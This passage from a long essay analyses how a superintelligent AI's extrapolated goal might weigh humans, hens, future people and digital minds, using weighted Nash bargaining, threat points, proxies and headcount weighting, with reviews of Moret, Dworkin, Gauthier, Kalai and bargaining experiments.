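Another commenter, Habryka, replied that this confuses morality with game theory. In Habryka's view, the base consists of humans because humans control what future AI systems will care about and need to coordinate with one another. They don't need to coordinate with animals, though Habryka allowed that they might need to with powerful AI systems. People who care about animals will bring that concern into the result. Habryka added that almost any reasonable division of influence would be far better than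 a fight over who rules the world, so the details aren't worth quarrelling over. It is also easier to check whether an AI's instructions follow a simple rule.

Another participant described how one exception might lead to others. If vegans can insist on adding animals, Mormons can insist on adding God, and other groups can demand a say for trees, the Earth, future people or their dead ancestors. If every group refuses to join without its own addition, the groups reach no agreement and the powerful get their way.

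Habryka's argument combines two rules that give different results. A base of the people whose cooperation the builders need would give heads of state and AI company staff far more weight than anyone else, and would give an isolated tribe none. One commenter predicted roughly this, with a few powerful people negotiating some ad hoc division. A reader on Arbital similarly argues that equal weight seems an odd way to avoid conflict, because it would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. The reader thinks a plan for keeping the peace would instead give each person enough influence to have no reason to break away.

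Giving every living human equal weight is already a moral choice, because bargaining power alone wouldn't produce that result. Designers who give infants equal weight despite their lack of power can't exclude hens merely because hens have none.

They can still make a strong argument that people would agree more easily on "every living human" than on "every sentient being". People seldom dispute who is a living human, but nobody knows for certain which invertebrates feel pain, and someone might build a computer program to look as though it feels pain.

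The warning about endless exceptions is weaker. Sentience is a reason to admit hens that doesn't apply to trees, the Earth or the dead. Someone who wants God's wishes included may not accept that reason, but rivals sometimes agree on irregular formulas, such as Luxembourg's vote in the Council of Ministers and the states' equal seats in the United States Senate. But the small states that benefited from those formulas took part in the talks and could refuse to sign. Hens can do neither, so they would get a separate share only if enough humans made it a condition of joining.

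A separate weight would then also come from human concern, as it stood at the time of the founding agreement. A share written into the rules would survive even if people later lost interest in hens, while influence that depends on people's wishes might not.

### Moret's comparison with a chief executive and with men

Moret imagines two other versions of CEV. One extrapolates only the chief executive of the laboratory that first builds a superintelligent AI, and the other extrapolates only men. Either might turn out well, since the executive might decide on reflection that everyone's interests count equally. We would still reject both if we could include all humans, because there's a real chance that the people left out would suffer. Moret argues that a humans-only scheme exposes non-humans to the same kind of risk.

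He thinks the risk to non-humans is greater, because people tend to care more about those who are close and similar to them. Men who reflected under ideal conditions would probably give women much more consideration than humanity would give hens or digital minds. He also points to factory farming, where humans cause animals immense suffering for the pleasure of eating them. If men had kept women in unbearable pain all their lives and killed almost all of them before adulthood, we would expect worse from a scheme that extrapolated only men. He argues that humanity's treatment of farm animals should likewise lower our expectations of a humans-only scheme.

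How much factory farming should lower our expectations of people's concern for animals depends on why they tolerate it. If they don't know what happens on the farms, or avoid thinking about it, the added knowledge and reflection in CEV might change their wishes. If they know and don't mind, it probably wouldn't. Cheap meat also currently requires animals, and a superintelligent AI might be able to make it without them. Factory farming is therefore better evidence of how people treat animals when treating them well is expensive than of what people would want if it added almost nothing to the price of meat.

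Moret's other examples don't depend on the price of meat. People might spread wildlife to other planets because they value life or enjoy nature, and microbes on a badly cleaned spaceship could eventually have the same result by accident. An AI might run internal programs that can suffer, or simulate human history and natural environments in such detail that the simulated creatures feel pain. Moret describes these as risks of astronomical suffering, meaning suffering that far exceeds all that has ever occurred on Earth.

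None of this requires anyone to hate animals. Some of the people who love wild animals most might be the most eager to fill another planet with predators and prey, so concern for animals could even make it more likely. This is a stronger reason against relying on human concern than factory farming is.

These harms also threaten non-humans more than they would excluded humans. Moret points out that digital minds may take few resources to copy, and that wild animals can suffer for generations without anyone keeping them in that condition. Humans in the same position would try to take control of whatever was hurting them. It is also harder to tell whether an unfamiliar mind is suffering, so someone could cause a great deal of pain without knowing it.

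His alternative, which he calls sentientist CEV, includes every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. He answers the worry about strange animal wishes by arguing that if predators wanted something that caused enormous suffering, the many beings who would suffer would have stronger wishes against it. He also thinks that including non-humans is more democratic, because the AI would affect them too.

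Moret answers the claim that a humans-only base is simpler by arguing that extrapolating a single person would be simpler still, and no better morally. This misses part of Yudkowsky's point, that rivals can agree on a simple boundary. But rivals wouldn't accept extrapolating only one person, even though it is simple, so Yudkowsky's argument can't rest on simplicity alone.

Moret's proposal includes every sentient being but gives no formula for how much each one counts. Under the weighted Nash rule, hens could therefore get anything from a thousandth of the land to nearly all of it. The proposal also adds new minds to the base once they exist, but doesn't specify their weight either.

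Some of his conclusions depend on the missing formula. He says inclusion would make it almost impossible for the AI's own actions to lead to astronomical suffering, because so many victims would object so strongly. That follows if the AI adds up wishes by number and strength. But if all non-humans together had a small fixed share of a weighted sum, humans who gained enough from a simulation could still outweigh the creatures suffering inside it.

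One of Moret's doubts about his own proposal concerns near misses, in which designers aim for a good goal and get it slightly wrong. An AI that valued digital minds might create huge numbers of them and then fail to detect their suffering or give it enough weight. An AI with a less admirable goal might not have created them. An accident could also reverse the goal, so that the AI maximised the opposite of what all sentient beings want. These worries partly offset his main argument, but he also warns that an AI indifferent to digital minds might accidentally create vast numbers of suffering programs, and nobody knows which danger is larger.

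He also fears a backlash. If some of the people making the decision strongly prefer a humans-only base, pressing them to include animals might leave the animals worse off than not trying. Yudkowsky's warning about a fight for control also applies here, since hens could be among those who lose from it. Moret concludes that we have very strong reasons to prefer his proposal if we could carry it out successfully, but that it is unclear whether we should try.

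### Counting concern for hens twice

If the hens get a proxy, the humans who care about them still add to the hens' share. Suppose the proxy has a weight of 0.2 and the humans have 0.8, and a tenth of the human weight belongs to people who want as much land as possible for hens. Those people add 0.08 to the proxy's 0.2, so the weighted Nash rule gives the hens 28 per cent of the land.

If the designers meant 0.2 to be the hens' total influence, this is too much. To correct it, they need a proxy weight w for which

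w + 0.1 × (1 − w) = 0.2,

which gives a w of about 0.11. The more supporters the hens have, the larger the correction.

| Share of humans who fully back the hens | Hens' total if the proxy has 0.2 | Proxy weight that brings the total to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 per cent | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 10 per cent | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 20 per cent | 0.36 | 0 |

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar objection to utilitarianism in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, which concern what a person will have or do themselves, from external preferences, which concern what other people will get. In one of his examples, the choice is between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If their preference counts, each swimmer benefits from someone else's preference as well as their own,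 which Dworkin called a form of double counting. He worried more about prejudice, since a preference that people of another race should get less would count against those people in the same way. He thought individual rights should protect people from the effects of external preferences.

Concern for hens is an external preference, and in a humans-only base it is the only representation hens have. If designers ignored external preferences altogether, the hens would be left with nothing. So anyone who accepts Dworkin's objection has a reason to give hens a weight of their own. The view that hens need no such weight depends on counting external preferences in full.

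The case for subtracting human concern from a proxy's weight is strongest when several voiceless groups need representation. If pandas and eels have proxies of equal weight, the pandas will have more influence merely because more people find them appealing. Subtracting each group's human support from its proxy's weight would make up for the difference by giving the eels' proxy more weight.

But subtraction also cancels the effect of the supporters' own influence. If some people use their share of influence to back an opera house, nobody reduces the singers' share to compensate, and it isn't obvious why people who use theirs to help hens should have it cancelled. Persuading more people to care would also gain the hens nothing at first. As supporters rose from 10 to 20 per cent of humans, the hens' total would stay at 0.2 while the proxy's weight fell to zero. The humans who don't care would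 still share 0.8 among fewer people, so each would have an eighth more weight than before.

The hens' supporters would then have a reason to hide their concern. If the 10 per cent said nothing, the proxy would keep its full 0.2 and the hens would still have 0.28 in total. Yudkowsky's plan for the contributors' vote deals with a similar problem by deleting any worry about the check from the simulated people, but nobody could do that to living voters. A fair correction would also have to count hostility. If some people want cockfights, the hens' proxy might need extra weight to offset them, and the designers would have to decide how much.

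The formula also assumes that each supporter backs the hens completely. If instead every human values land for people nine times as much as land for hens, a proxy weight of 0.2 gets the hens 22.5 per cent of the land. If designers cut the proxy's weight to 0.11 because average concern for the hens was a tenth, the hens would get only 12.5 per cent. The proxy would need a weight of about 0.18 for the hens to get 20 per cent.

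Whether to subtract human concern for the hens from their proxy's weight depends on what that weight is for. If it protects the hens from human indifference, they need it only when human concern falls short, and the designers can reduce it as that concern grows. If it represents what the hens themselves are owed, the designers have no reason to reduce it, because any support from humans is in addition to that.

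## Threat points that voiceless beings do not have

A proxy's weight applies only to what an agreement adds, so how much the weight matters depends on what each side would have without an agreement. In the earlier land example, both sides got nothing if the talks failed. But humans don't need hens' consent to use land. Suppose humans can farm nine tenths of the land alone, and the last tenth is scrub with so many insects that humans can't use it unless hens eat them. If the talks fail, the humans keep 0.9 of the land and the hens get nothing.

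### What is left to share

Let each side's utility again equal its share. Economists call this transferable utility, because whatever one side gives up, the other gains in full. If the hens get x and their proxy has a weight of w out of a total of one, the weighted Nash rule maximises

(x − d_hens)^w × (1 − x − d_humans)^(1 − w),

where the d's are what each side has without a deal. As before, the product peaks where the hens' proportional gain from a little more land, now w/(x − d_hens), equals the humans' proportional loss, now (1 − w)/(1 − x − d_humans). That happens when

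hens' share = d_hens + w × (1 − d_hens − d_humans).

Each side therefore keeps what it would have had anyway, and the weights divide the rest.

In the scrubland case, only a tenth of the land is left to divide, so no weight can get the hens more than that. A weight of 0.2 gets them 0.02 of the land, a weight of 0.5 gets them 0.05, and a weight of 0.99 gets them just under 0.1. These exact shares assume that utility is proportional to land. The ceiling doesn't depend on that assumption, because the humans won't accept less than the 0.9 they can have alone, however much more land would benefit the hens. If people could clear the scrub themselves, the ceiling would be zero. Most voiceless beings are in roughly that position, including the people of 2300, who have nothing they could withhold from us.

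Now suppose a law forbids anyone to use the land until both sides agree. This veto cuts the humans' fallback from 0.9 to 0, and the hens' share rises from 0.02 to 0.2 with no change in their proxy's weight. Doubling the weight without changing the fallbacks would have raised their share to only 0.04.

Giving the hens a guaranteed minimum raises their share more than lowering the humans' fallback by the same amount. With a weight of 0.2, each extra 0.01 in the hens' fallback adds 0.008 to their share, while each 0.01 taken from the humans' fallback adds only 0.002. This gap widens as the proxy's weight gets smaller.

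### Choosing the default

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that when the parties are moral theories within one person, there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. They treat the disagreement point as something to choose, and judge each choice by whether it leads to sensible results. When the parties are people and hens, there is such a fact, since people would take the land if there were no agreement, but it may be a poor basis for a fair division.

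The table shows what several candidates would give a proxy with a weight of 0.2. Only the first row includes the scrub. The other rows assume that either side could use any of the land.

| Disagreement point | Hens without a deal | Humans without a deal | Hens' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| No contact, hens there first | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Worst outcome, where the worst is having no land | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
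| Worst outcome, where hens could be caged | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random dictator | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Endowment of a fifth for the hens | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Using the status quo as the threat point is practical because nobody ends up worse off than they are now, so everyone has a reason to join. But it also protects every existing holding, however people acquired it. Whoever is happiest with the default can hold out for the best terms, and they aren't always the rich. If the default were that humanity had no future, people who think it wrong to have children would have the strongest bargaining position.

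A no-contact default gives each side what it would have had if the two had never met. This cancels any advantage that humans gained by harming hens. If wild fowl had the land to themselves before people arrived, they get all of it. If both had always lived there, each would have had the whole unit without the other, so their fallbacks add up to two units and no agreement can satisfy both. Farm hens, digital minds and our descendants are harder cases because they wouldn't exist without humans. Someone would have to decide what never existing is worth. Counting it as zero would make any life barely worth living look like a generous gain from cooperation.

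Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's "anti-utopia" point assigns each party its worst outcome among the available options. This removes the humans' initial advantage, and if having no land is the worst outcome for either side, the hens get their full fifth of the land. But suppose one option is to cage the hens, which is as bad for them as having all the land is good. The Nash rule then counts letting them out as a gain of 1. The formula gives the hens a value of −0.6, which no division of land can produce, so the best available outcome under the rule is to free them and give them no land. Their proxy would need more than half the total weight for them to get any land.

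Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose dealing with atrocious options by ignoring any that could be improved for one party without making another worse off. This may not help here. If cages make eggs cheaper, opening them would raise the price humans pay, so the option of keeping hens caged would not be ignored.

The choice of default can also reverse a decision between two policies. Suppose one party cares about suffering wherever it occurs and another cares only about its own neighbourhood. Measured from the status quo, option A is worth 2 to the first party and 10 to the second, while option B is worth 4 and 6. B wins because its product is larger, 24 against 20. Measured from the worst possible future, which contains immense suffering far away, A is worth 10,002 and 12, and B is worth 10,004 and 8. A now wins, with a product of about 120,000 against about 80,000. The first party's gain from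 B is twice its gain from A when measured from the status quo, but only about 0.02 per cent larger when measured from the worst future. A proxy for animals is likely to be in the first party's position, so its supporters should be wary of a worst-case default, even though it sounds like the one most sympathetic to victims.

If the default is the random dictator's lottery, the hens' proxy has a one-in-five chance of deciding alone. When utility is proportional to land, the two sides' fallbacks add up to one, so there is nothing left to bargain over. When utility is the square root of the share, some divisions are better for both sides than the lottery. The weighted rule picks one that gives the hens slightly under a tenth of the land, about half of what they get when both fallbacks are zero. The hens' low weight reduces their share in two ways, by lowering their odds in the lottery and by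 giving them less of the gains over it. If the two sides divided those gains with equal exponents, the hens would get 18 per cent of the land.

### Endowments and lottery tickets

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) uses equal exponents and puts the weights entirely into the fallbacks. The paper considers a person who has money to give away but is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory's representative owns a share of the money, in proportion to the person's confidence in that theory, and may spend it alone. The representatives make a deal only when all of them prefer it.

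Suppose the person has 60 per cent confidence in a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and 40 per cent in one that favours local soup kitchens. The theories' representatives have nothing to offer each other, so the money splits 60 to 40. Kaczmarek and colleagues think many people find this split intuitive. They point out that adding up each theory's scores, weighted by confidence, would usually send all the money to one charity.

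A deal becomes possible when the representatives would otherwise undo each other's work. In another of the paper's cases, one representative wants to fund fertility treatment and the other wants to fund contraception. Each controls half the money. If each rates its own cause at 10 and the other's at −10, both end up at zero when each funds its own cause. Both rate malaria nets at 3, so they agree to spend everything on nets, which neither would have chosen alone.

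An endowment suits hens well because it doesn't depend on anyone negotiating skilfully for them. If they own a fifth of the land, they keep it whatever the exponents are and however the talks go. But the theory can't determine how much land they own, in the way that a person's confidence in soup kitchens determines how much money their representative gets. People who disagreed about how much weight hens should have would therefore disagree about how much land to give them.

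Endowments can also make compromise rare. One research team built a working moral parliament to divide a charitable budget. At first, the default if the worldviews failed to agree was that each would spend its own share. Most worldviews already had a project that suited them very well, so every proposed compromise left at least one of them worse off than spending its share alone. When the team changed the default to a neutral zero, compromises appeared, but many of the parties would have preferred to keep their share.

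Suppose humans own four fifths of the land and hens one fifth, and neither side cares about the other's favourite use. If they pool the land for a shared orchard, the humans get one unit of orchard instead of 0.8 units of their favourite use, so they agree only if a unit of orchard is at least 0.8 times as good for them as a unit of that use. The hens agree if it is at least 0.2 times as good for them as their own favourite use. A small owner will therefore accept many compromises, but it contributes so little land that a large owner seldom gains from pooling with it.

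When a choice can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each representative a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals its share. The winner decides alone, but the representatives can make deals before the draw. In their example, ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. A canary's life matters as much as a giraffe's on one theory and a quarter as much on the other, and the person deciding considers the theories equally likely. Blocking one shaft saves every animal in it and drowns those in the other, while blocking neither saves six giraffes and 12 canaries. A coin toss between the shafts has an expected value of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither is worth 18 and 9 based on the number of survivors (Kaczmarek and colleagues' table gives 16 and 8), so both representatives agree to it before the draw.

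If two theories recommend opposite options, no deal is possible and the lottery has to decide. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about this. One finds it plausible to settle by lot whether to push a man in front of a trolley, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore also describe a version in which the person takes the option most likely to win the lottery. That version is much worse for hens. If the land had to go whole to one side and no orchard was possible, their 20 per cent chance would always lose to the other side's 80 per cent.

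An endowment also gives its owner no say over anything outside it. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe George, who could spend his savings on malaria nets or on his dream car. His common-sense theory permits either. His utilitarian theory favors the nets but has nothing to trade that matters under the common-sense theory, and they conclude that both choices are acceptable. Many kindnesses to hens would be similar. Letting them onto the stubble after harvest might make no difference to the farmer, who would then have no reason to agree or refuse.

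### Whether power should set the starting point

David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that moral rules are justified when rational, self-interested people would accept them, because each gains from everyone's restraint. His bargaining rule differs from Nash's, but under both, a party must have something to offer the others. He accepted that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside such a morality.

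Animals can be useful to people and still have no bargaining power. Hens lay eggs and eat pests, but a hen can't withhold her eggs until the terms improve, so people get the benefit without making any concession.

Between people, Gauthier did not allow force to set the terms in this way. He imagined masters who offer to free their slaves if the slaves will keep serving them voluntarily. Both sides would gain, since the masters would no longer have to spend resources on coercion and the slaves would no longer be whipped. Gauthier thought the former slaves would have no reason to keep this bargain, because its terms made sense only while slavery was in place. His starting point for bargaining removes anything a party gained by making another worse off than if the first party had been absent. That is close to the no-contact default, and wild animals would do well under it. Gauthier didn't extend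 it to them, because he thought it bound only parties who could expect to benefit from cooperating.

The practical argument for his view is that an agreement that gives the strong less than they could take needs something other than self-interest to hold it together. But if a lack of power excludes hens, it also excludes infants and everyone born after we die, and most people who accept the argument about hens would not accept it about their grandchildren. The same argument would exclude workers once machines made them unnecessary.

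John Rawls had already rejected the approach in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), writing that giving to each according to their threat advantage is not a conception of justice. Brian Barry later called the two camps justice as mutual advantage and justice as impartiality. On the impartial view, terms are fair if people could accept them without anyone exploiting superior strength. Rawls tried to secure this by having people choose principles without knowing who they would turn out to be. He applied the idea only to persons, but Mark Rowlands argued in *Animal Rights* (1998) that the choosers shouldn't know their species either, since nobody earns it.

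In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if any principle allowing it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. In *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* (1982), he suggested that a trustee could reject principles on behalf of a being that cannot assess them. The being must have a good of its own, comparable enough with ours to weigh against it, and there must be something it is like to be that being. The ability to feel pain is evidence that a being meets both conditions. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he presented trusteeship as one possible way to include animals but left the matter open.

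The strength of an objection from Scanlon's trustee depends on how badly a principle would affect the hens, compared with how badly the alternatives would affect others, and not on what the hens could do if the talks failed. In Nash bargaining, though, an objection has no effect unless it changes a fallback, a utility or a weight. Designers who agree with Scanlon would have to either set the defaults as if the hens could refuse, or replace bargaining with a method that compares burdens directly.

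Gauthier's argument is strongest as a prediction of which agreements powerful people will keep. It is weaker as advice to someone designing a scheme from scratch, because that person has to choose a default and is responsible for the choice regardless of who is powerful.

### Experiments with a powerless recipient

Economists have tested what people give to someone who can't refuse. In the ordinary ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide some money and a responder accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In 1998, Werner Güth and Eric van Damme added a third player, called the dummy, who had no say and received whatever the proposal assigned.

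*Tests of Difference Aversion to Explain Anomalies in Simple Bargaining Games* (Kagel and Wolfe, 2000) summarises the results of Güth and van Damme's experiment. Proposers had 120 points to divide. They split nearly all of them between themselves and the responder, and left the dummy very little. Responders who could see the whole proposal almost never rejected it, and Güth and van Damme found no rejection that they could attribute to the dummy's low share. The veto protected the responder, and proposers took the points they gave the responder from the dummy's share.

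The powerless player did better in a much larger test, in which Güth, Carsten Schmidt and Matthias Sutter invited readers of a German newspaper to play a similar game. Thousands took part, and many proposed an equal split. Gauthier's theory would predict next to nothing for the powerless player, so goodwill clearly matters. But a player who has no other protection does badly when the proposer lacks goodwill.

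Kagel and Wolfe's experiment tested whether responders would take account of a bystander when rejecting an offer. The proposer divided 15 dollars among three people, and one of the other two, chosen at random, responded. If the responder rejected the offer, the proposer and the responder got nothing, but the third person, the bystander, received a consolation prize of 0, 1, 3 or 12 dollars, depending on the session. According to two leading economic theories, people reject low offers because they dislike inequality. If so, a large prize should have ended rejections, because a responder who rejected would get nothing while the bystander got 12 dollars.

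The prize made almost no difference. Responders rejected 21 per cent of offers when there was no prize and about 20 per cent when it was 12 dollars. Rejection rates also didn't change when a rejection cost the bystander money. Responders reacted to their own share, rejecting 80 per cent of offers below 2.50 dollars and 12 per cent of the others. They seem to have been punishing stingy proposers without thinking much about the bystander.

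Most proposals gave the bystander as much as the player with the veto, because the proposer couldn't know which of the two would get it. In Güth and van Damme's game, the proposer did know, and paid only the player with the veto. Similarly, if humans had to make their offer before the veto was assigned by lot to one of several animal proxies, neglecting any of them would be risky. One veto could then protect hens, pigs and fish, provided that each proxy was willing to use it.

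People who share power pay somewhat more attention to one another. *Social Preferences in Three-Player Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Riedl and Výrašteková, 2002) reports an experiment in which both responders had a veto and stated in advance which offers they would accept. About half considered only their own share. The rest also considered the other responder's share, some rejecting offers that gave that responder too little and others rejecting offers that gave that responder too much. Responders rejected offers less often when rejection would have made the other responder considerably richer.

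These experiments are weak evidence of how people would treat animals. The dummies were human adults who came to collect money, and a proposer could easily imagine being one of them. An equal split among three people is an obvious benchmark, but nobody knows what an equal split with a hen would be. The money was also a windfall from the experimenters, whereas a farmer asked to give up a field loses something he already has. Nobody in these games was assigned to speak for the dummy. The experiments do give a reason not to leave the hens' protection to a human veto holder with interests of their own, since the responders best placed to protect a powerless person mostly used their veto for themselves.

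### Giving hens something to bargain with

The law can create bargaining power for animals that have none. The philosopher John Hadley has proposed, most fully in *Animal Property Rights* (2015), that wild animals should have property rights in the territory required to meet their basic needs. Guardians would act for them, and landowners would have to negotiate with the guardians before clearing or building on that territory. The animals' own use of the land would help determine its boundaries.

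Such a right changes both fallbacks. Suppose hens own a tenth of all the land, and their tenth is good farmland. Humans can then farm only 0.8 without a deal, and the remaining 0.1 is scrub that the two sides can still clear together. The hens get their 0.1 plus a fifth of the scrub, or 0.12 of the land. A full veto would give them 0.2. But the veto's value depends much more on the proxy's weight than the property right's value does. If the proxy's weight were only 0.05, the hens would get 0.05 of the land with the veto and 0.105 with the property right. The property right is better for them whenever the weight is below about 0.11.

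For people not yet born, writers have mostly proposed vetoes, often temporary ones. Kristian Skagen Ekeli suggested in 2009 that a third of a parliament's members should be able to delay a law until after the next election if it might seriously harm future people. A delay strengthens the proxy's position only as far as it worsens the other side's fallback. If waiting would lower the humans' fallback from 0.9 to 0.8, a proxy with a weight of 0.2 would get 0.04 instead of 0.02.

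A veto over new decisions also protects existing practices. It could stop a new road through a forest, but it couldn't close a factory farm that opened 40 years ago, because the farm keeps running while the parties disagree. To help the hens on that farm, the law would have to make the farm's permit expire unless their proxy agreed to renew it. A guardian's power to delay laws could also harm future people, since some of those laws would cut pollution.

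All such powers depend on the people they restrain. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and never replaced him after his term ended in 2006. A trade union that loses its legal rights can still strike, but a hen whose guardian loses office has no way to put pressure on anyone. Land titles probably last longer than offices, because the courts that would have to cancel them also protect everyone else's land.

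### Threats

Nash's original theory took the disagreement point as given, but in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) he let the parties choose it. Each side first commits to what it will do if the talks fail. The two threats together set the disagreement point, and the parties then divide the gains as before. Later work by Sákovics also derives the terms of agreement from how the parties expect an open conflict to end. It describes a settlement as a series of partial agreements, each shaped by the parties' relative power. Hens would lose any open conflict, so each partial agreement would start from their expected defeat.

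The earlier formula shows which threats would pay. Rearranged, it is

hens' share = w + (1 − w) × d_hens − w × d_humans.

With a weight of 0.2, the proxy gains from any threat that would harm the humans more than four times as much as the hens. Suppose neither side gets anything without a deal, and the proxy then threatens harm as bad for humans as losing all the land. The humans' fallback drops from 0 to −1, and the hens' share rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The proxy has won the extra land by extortion, and the hens' needs have not changed. If it had to carry out the threat, people would suffer and might take revenge on the hens.

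The humans have far better threats. They gain from any threat that would hurt the hens more than a quarter as much as it would hurt the humans, because the side with more weight gains more from lowering the other's fallback. They also control the hens' food, space and lives. If they threaten a mild cruelty, a tenth as bad as having all the land is good, the hens' share falls from 0.2 to 0.12. A threat two and a half times as harsh reduces it to zero. Voiceless beings make good hostages, because they can't hide or fight back and their proxy has a duty to care what happens to them. Digital minds might be the most vulnerable, since whoever owns the computer could threaten any number of copies.

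A designer could refuse to count threats by fixing the default in advance and ignoring what anyone promises to do if the talks fail. That works if the designer can tell a threat from an ordinary plan. A farmer who says he'll build cages unless he gets more land may be bluffing to improve his terms, or he may want the cages because they let him produce eggs cheaply.

Another approach is to find a bargaining rule under which players gain nothing by making threats. Diffractor's online post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* discusses rules that calculate payoffs by dividing the players into two opposing coalitions, each trying to maximise its own total minus the other's. Under such a rule, hurting the other side counts as much as helping your own, so a player can gain by inventing a torture device. Diffractor looks for fallbacks in which the players keep acting sensibly after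 talks break down, instead of doing the worst thing they can think of.

Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value, goes further. It applies to games in which players can pay one another, and averages over the possible orders in which they take the initiative. Giving one player a button that only destroys another's utility leaves the payoffs unchanged, so no player gains by building one. A threat still works if carrying it out would benefit the person making it, but only up to the size of that benefit. If an action would gain you 10 dollars and cost me 100, I pay you about 10 dollars not to take it, which is much less than I would have paid to avoid the loss. Diffractor hasn't proved that this is the only reasonable threat-resistant rule, and presents parts of it as unfinished.

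For hens, such a rule would be a partial improvement. Cages whose only purpose was to frighten the hens' proxy would lose all bargaining value, but cages that lowered the price of eggs would keep some, because the farmer gives up a benefit by not building them. The proxy would have to compensate him for that benefit, which it can do only if the hens own something. The rule also tends to make owners give up things they don't value. If a baker would otherwise throw out a loaf, he has to sell it to a customer for almost nothing, because his only alternative is to refuse for no benefit. Likewise, a farmer who doesn't care whether hens use his stubble would have to let them in.

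## Weight by number of beings

So far the split of 80 per cent for the humans and 20 for the hens has had no justification. The obvious way to justify a split is to count the beings in each group. If every being has the same weight, a group's weight is the number of its members, and 80 to 20 would be right for four people and one hen.

Bargaining theory gives this idea some support. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, kept all of Nash's assumptions except symmetry, which requires a rule to treat the two bargainers alike. He showed that the rules this allows are exactly those that result from applying the ordinary Nash rule to copies of the two bargainers. With four identical humans and one hen, each a separate party, the product to maximise is (1 − x)⁴ × x, where x is the hen's share. It is largest when x is a fifth, the same result as giving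 the humans as a group a weight of 0.8 and the hen 0.2. This holds whether the members of a group use its land in common or divide it equally, because dividing it among n members only divides the product by nⁿ, which is the same for every x.

Weighting by headcount can justify a result that looked like a mistake earlier, when a second proxy joined the talks for the same hens and their share rose from half to two thirds. If there are two hens and each has a proxy, two thirds is the right share by headcount.

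Kalai's result doesn't show that weights should come from counting, since a weight of four to one could also reflect patience, skill or a designer's preference. It also assumes that every copy can refuse a deal, so weighting by headcount gives a billion hens what they would get if each had a veto, which no hen has. People who think power should set the terms will see no reason to pretend that hens have vetoes, while for people who think hens' interests count regardless of their power, the imaginary vetoes are only a way to include that view in the formula.

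### One proxy for a billion hens

In practice, one proxy would speak for all of a billion hens. If the bargaining rule counts that proxy as one party, the hens can lose almost everything.

In 1977, the game theorist John Harsanyi described how parties can lose by bargaining together. Three equal parties who divide one unit under the Nash rule get a third each. If two of them merge and the rule counts them as one party, they get half between them instead of two thirds. In *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues define this paradox as an individual being worse off bargaining as a member of a coalition than bargaining alone. The pair loses because a party's share depends on its power to refuse a deal, and merging leaves the two with a single refusal.

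Suppose that 8.2 billion humans and a billion hens divide the Earth's land, about 149 million square kilometres, and that nobody gets any without a deal. If every being is a party, each gets about 1.6 hectares and the hens together get 11 per cent. If the hens count as one party while the humans still count singly, the hens together get one person's share, about 1.8 hectares, or one square metre for every 55,000 birds. If the humans also negotiate as one party, the hens get half the land. A designer who promises the hens "a seat at the table" could mean either of the last two arrangements.

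Bergantiños and colleagues think the paradox matters less when coalitions are fixed and their members can't leave. Their example is countries, each treated as a coalition of local governments, negotiating over greenhouse gas emissions. Hens can't leave their group to bargain alone either, but they never agreed to join it. The designer grouped them, and the paradox shows what they lose as a result.

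Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, proposed a way for groups to bargain. Their solution raises each member's gain to the power of one divided by the size of its group. In a group of a billion hens, each hen's exponent is a billionth. Every hen gets something, as under the ordinary Nash rule, but the exponents in each group add up to one, so the formula still counts each group once. When two of Harsanyi's three parties merge, each of the two has an exponent of a half and still gets a quarter.

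Bergantiños and colleagues show that several other solutions from the theory of games between groups lead to this formula. This is weaker support for counting each group once than it looks, because two of the three sets of axioms they use to derive the formula already require every group to get the same total when the groups split a single unit. Someone who thinks a billion hens should get more than one hen does would reject that axiom.

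Sharing one proxy can still help the hens. Chae and Heidhues find that forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining, where nobody gains anything unless everyone agrees, but that it can in other situations. Suppose people can use the scrub only if hens eat the insects, and any hundred of the thousand hens could do the work. People can replace a single hen that refuses, but a proxy for all thousand can keep the scrub closed. When humans need some of the animals but no particular one, a single representative gives the animals some bargaining power, even if the rule counts it as only one party.

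Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, identify a family of rules in which the bargaining power of a group with c members is proportional to c raised to some power α, which is zero or more. If α is 0, every group has equal power. If α is 1, power is proportional to headcount, and if α is ½, it is proportional to the square root of headcount.

Harsanyi's example shows that headcount, where α is 1, is the only weighting under which it doesn't matter how the groups are drawn. When two of the three parties merge, their joint share stays at two thirds if α is 1, but falls to 0.5 if α is 0 and to 0.59 if α is ½, and rises to 0.8 if α is 2. Under the square-root rule, a billion hens in one group have a weight of about 31,600, but the same hens in a thousand flocks of a million have a weight of a million. A designer who chose that rule would have to decide whether the hens of Brazil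 and the hens of France are one group or two, and would face lobbying over the decision.

### Twenty quadrillion ants

Weighting by headcount is a problem because most animals are very small. In 2022, Patrick Schultheiss, Sabine Nooten and colleagues estimated that Earth has about 20 quadrillion ants, or some 2.4 million for every human. The table shows how much weight and land 8.2 billion humans would have if they divided the Earth with the ants alone under the weighted Nash rule, and if no one got any land without a deal.

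| How the ants count | Humans' weight | Humans' land |
|---|---|---|
| Each ant once | 0.00004 per cent | 61 square kilometres |
| Square root of their number | 0.06 per cent | 95,000 square kilometres |
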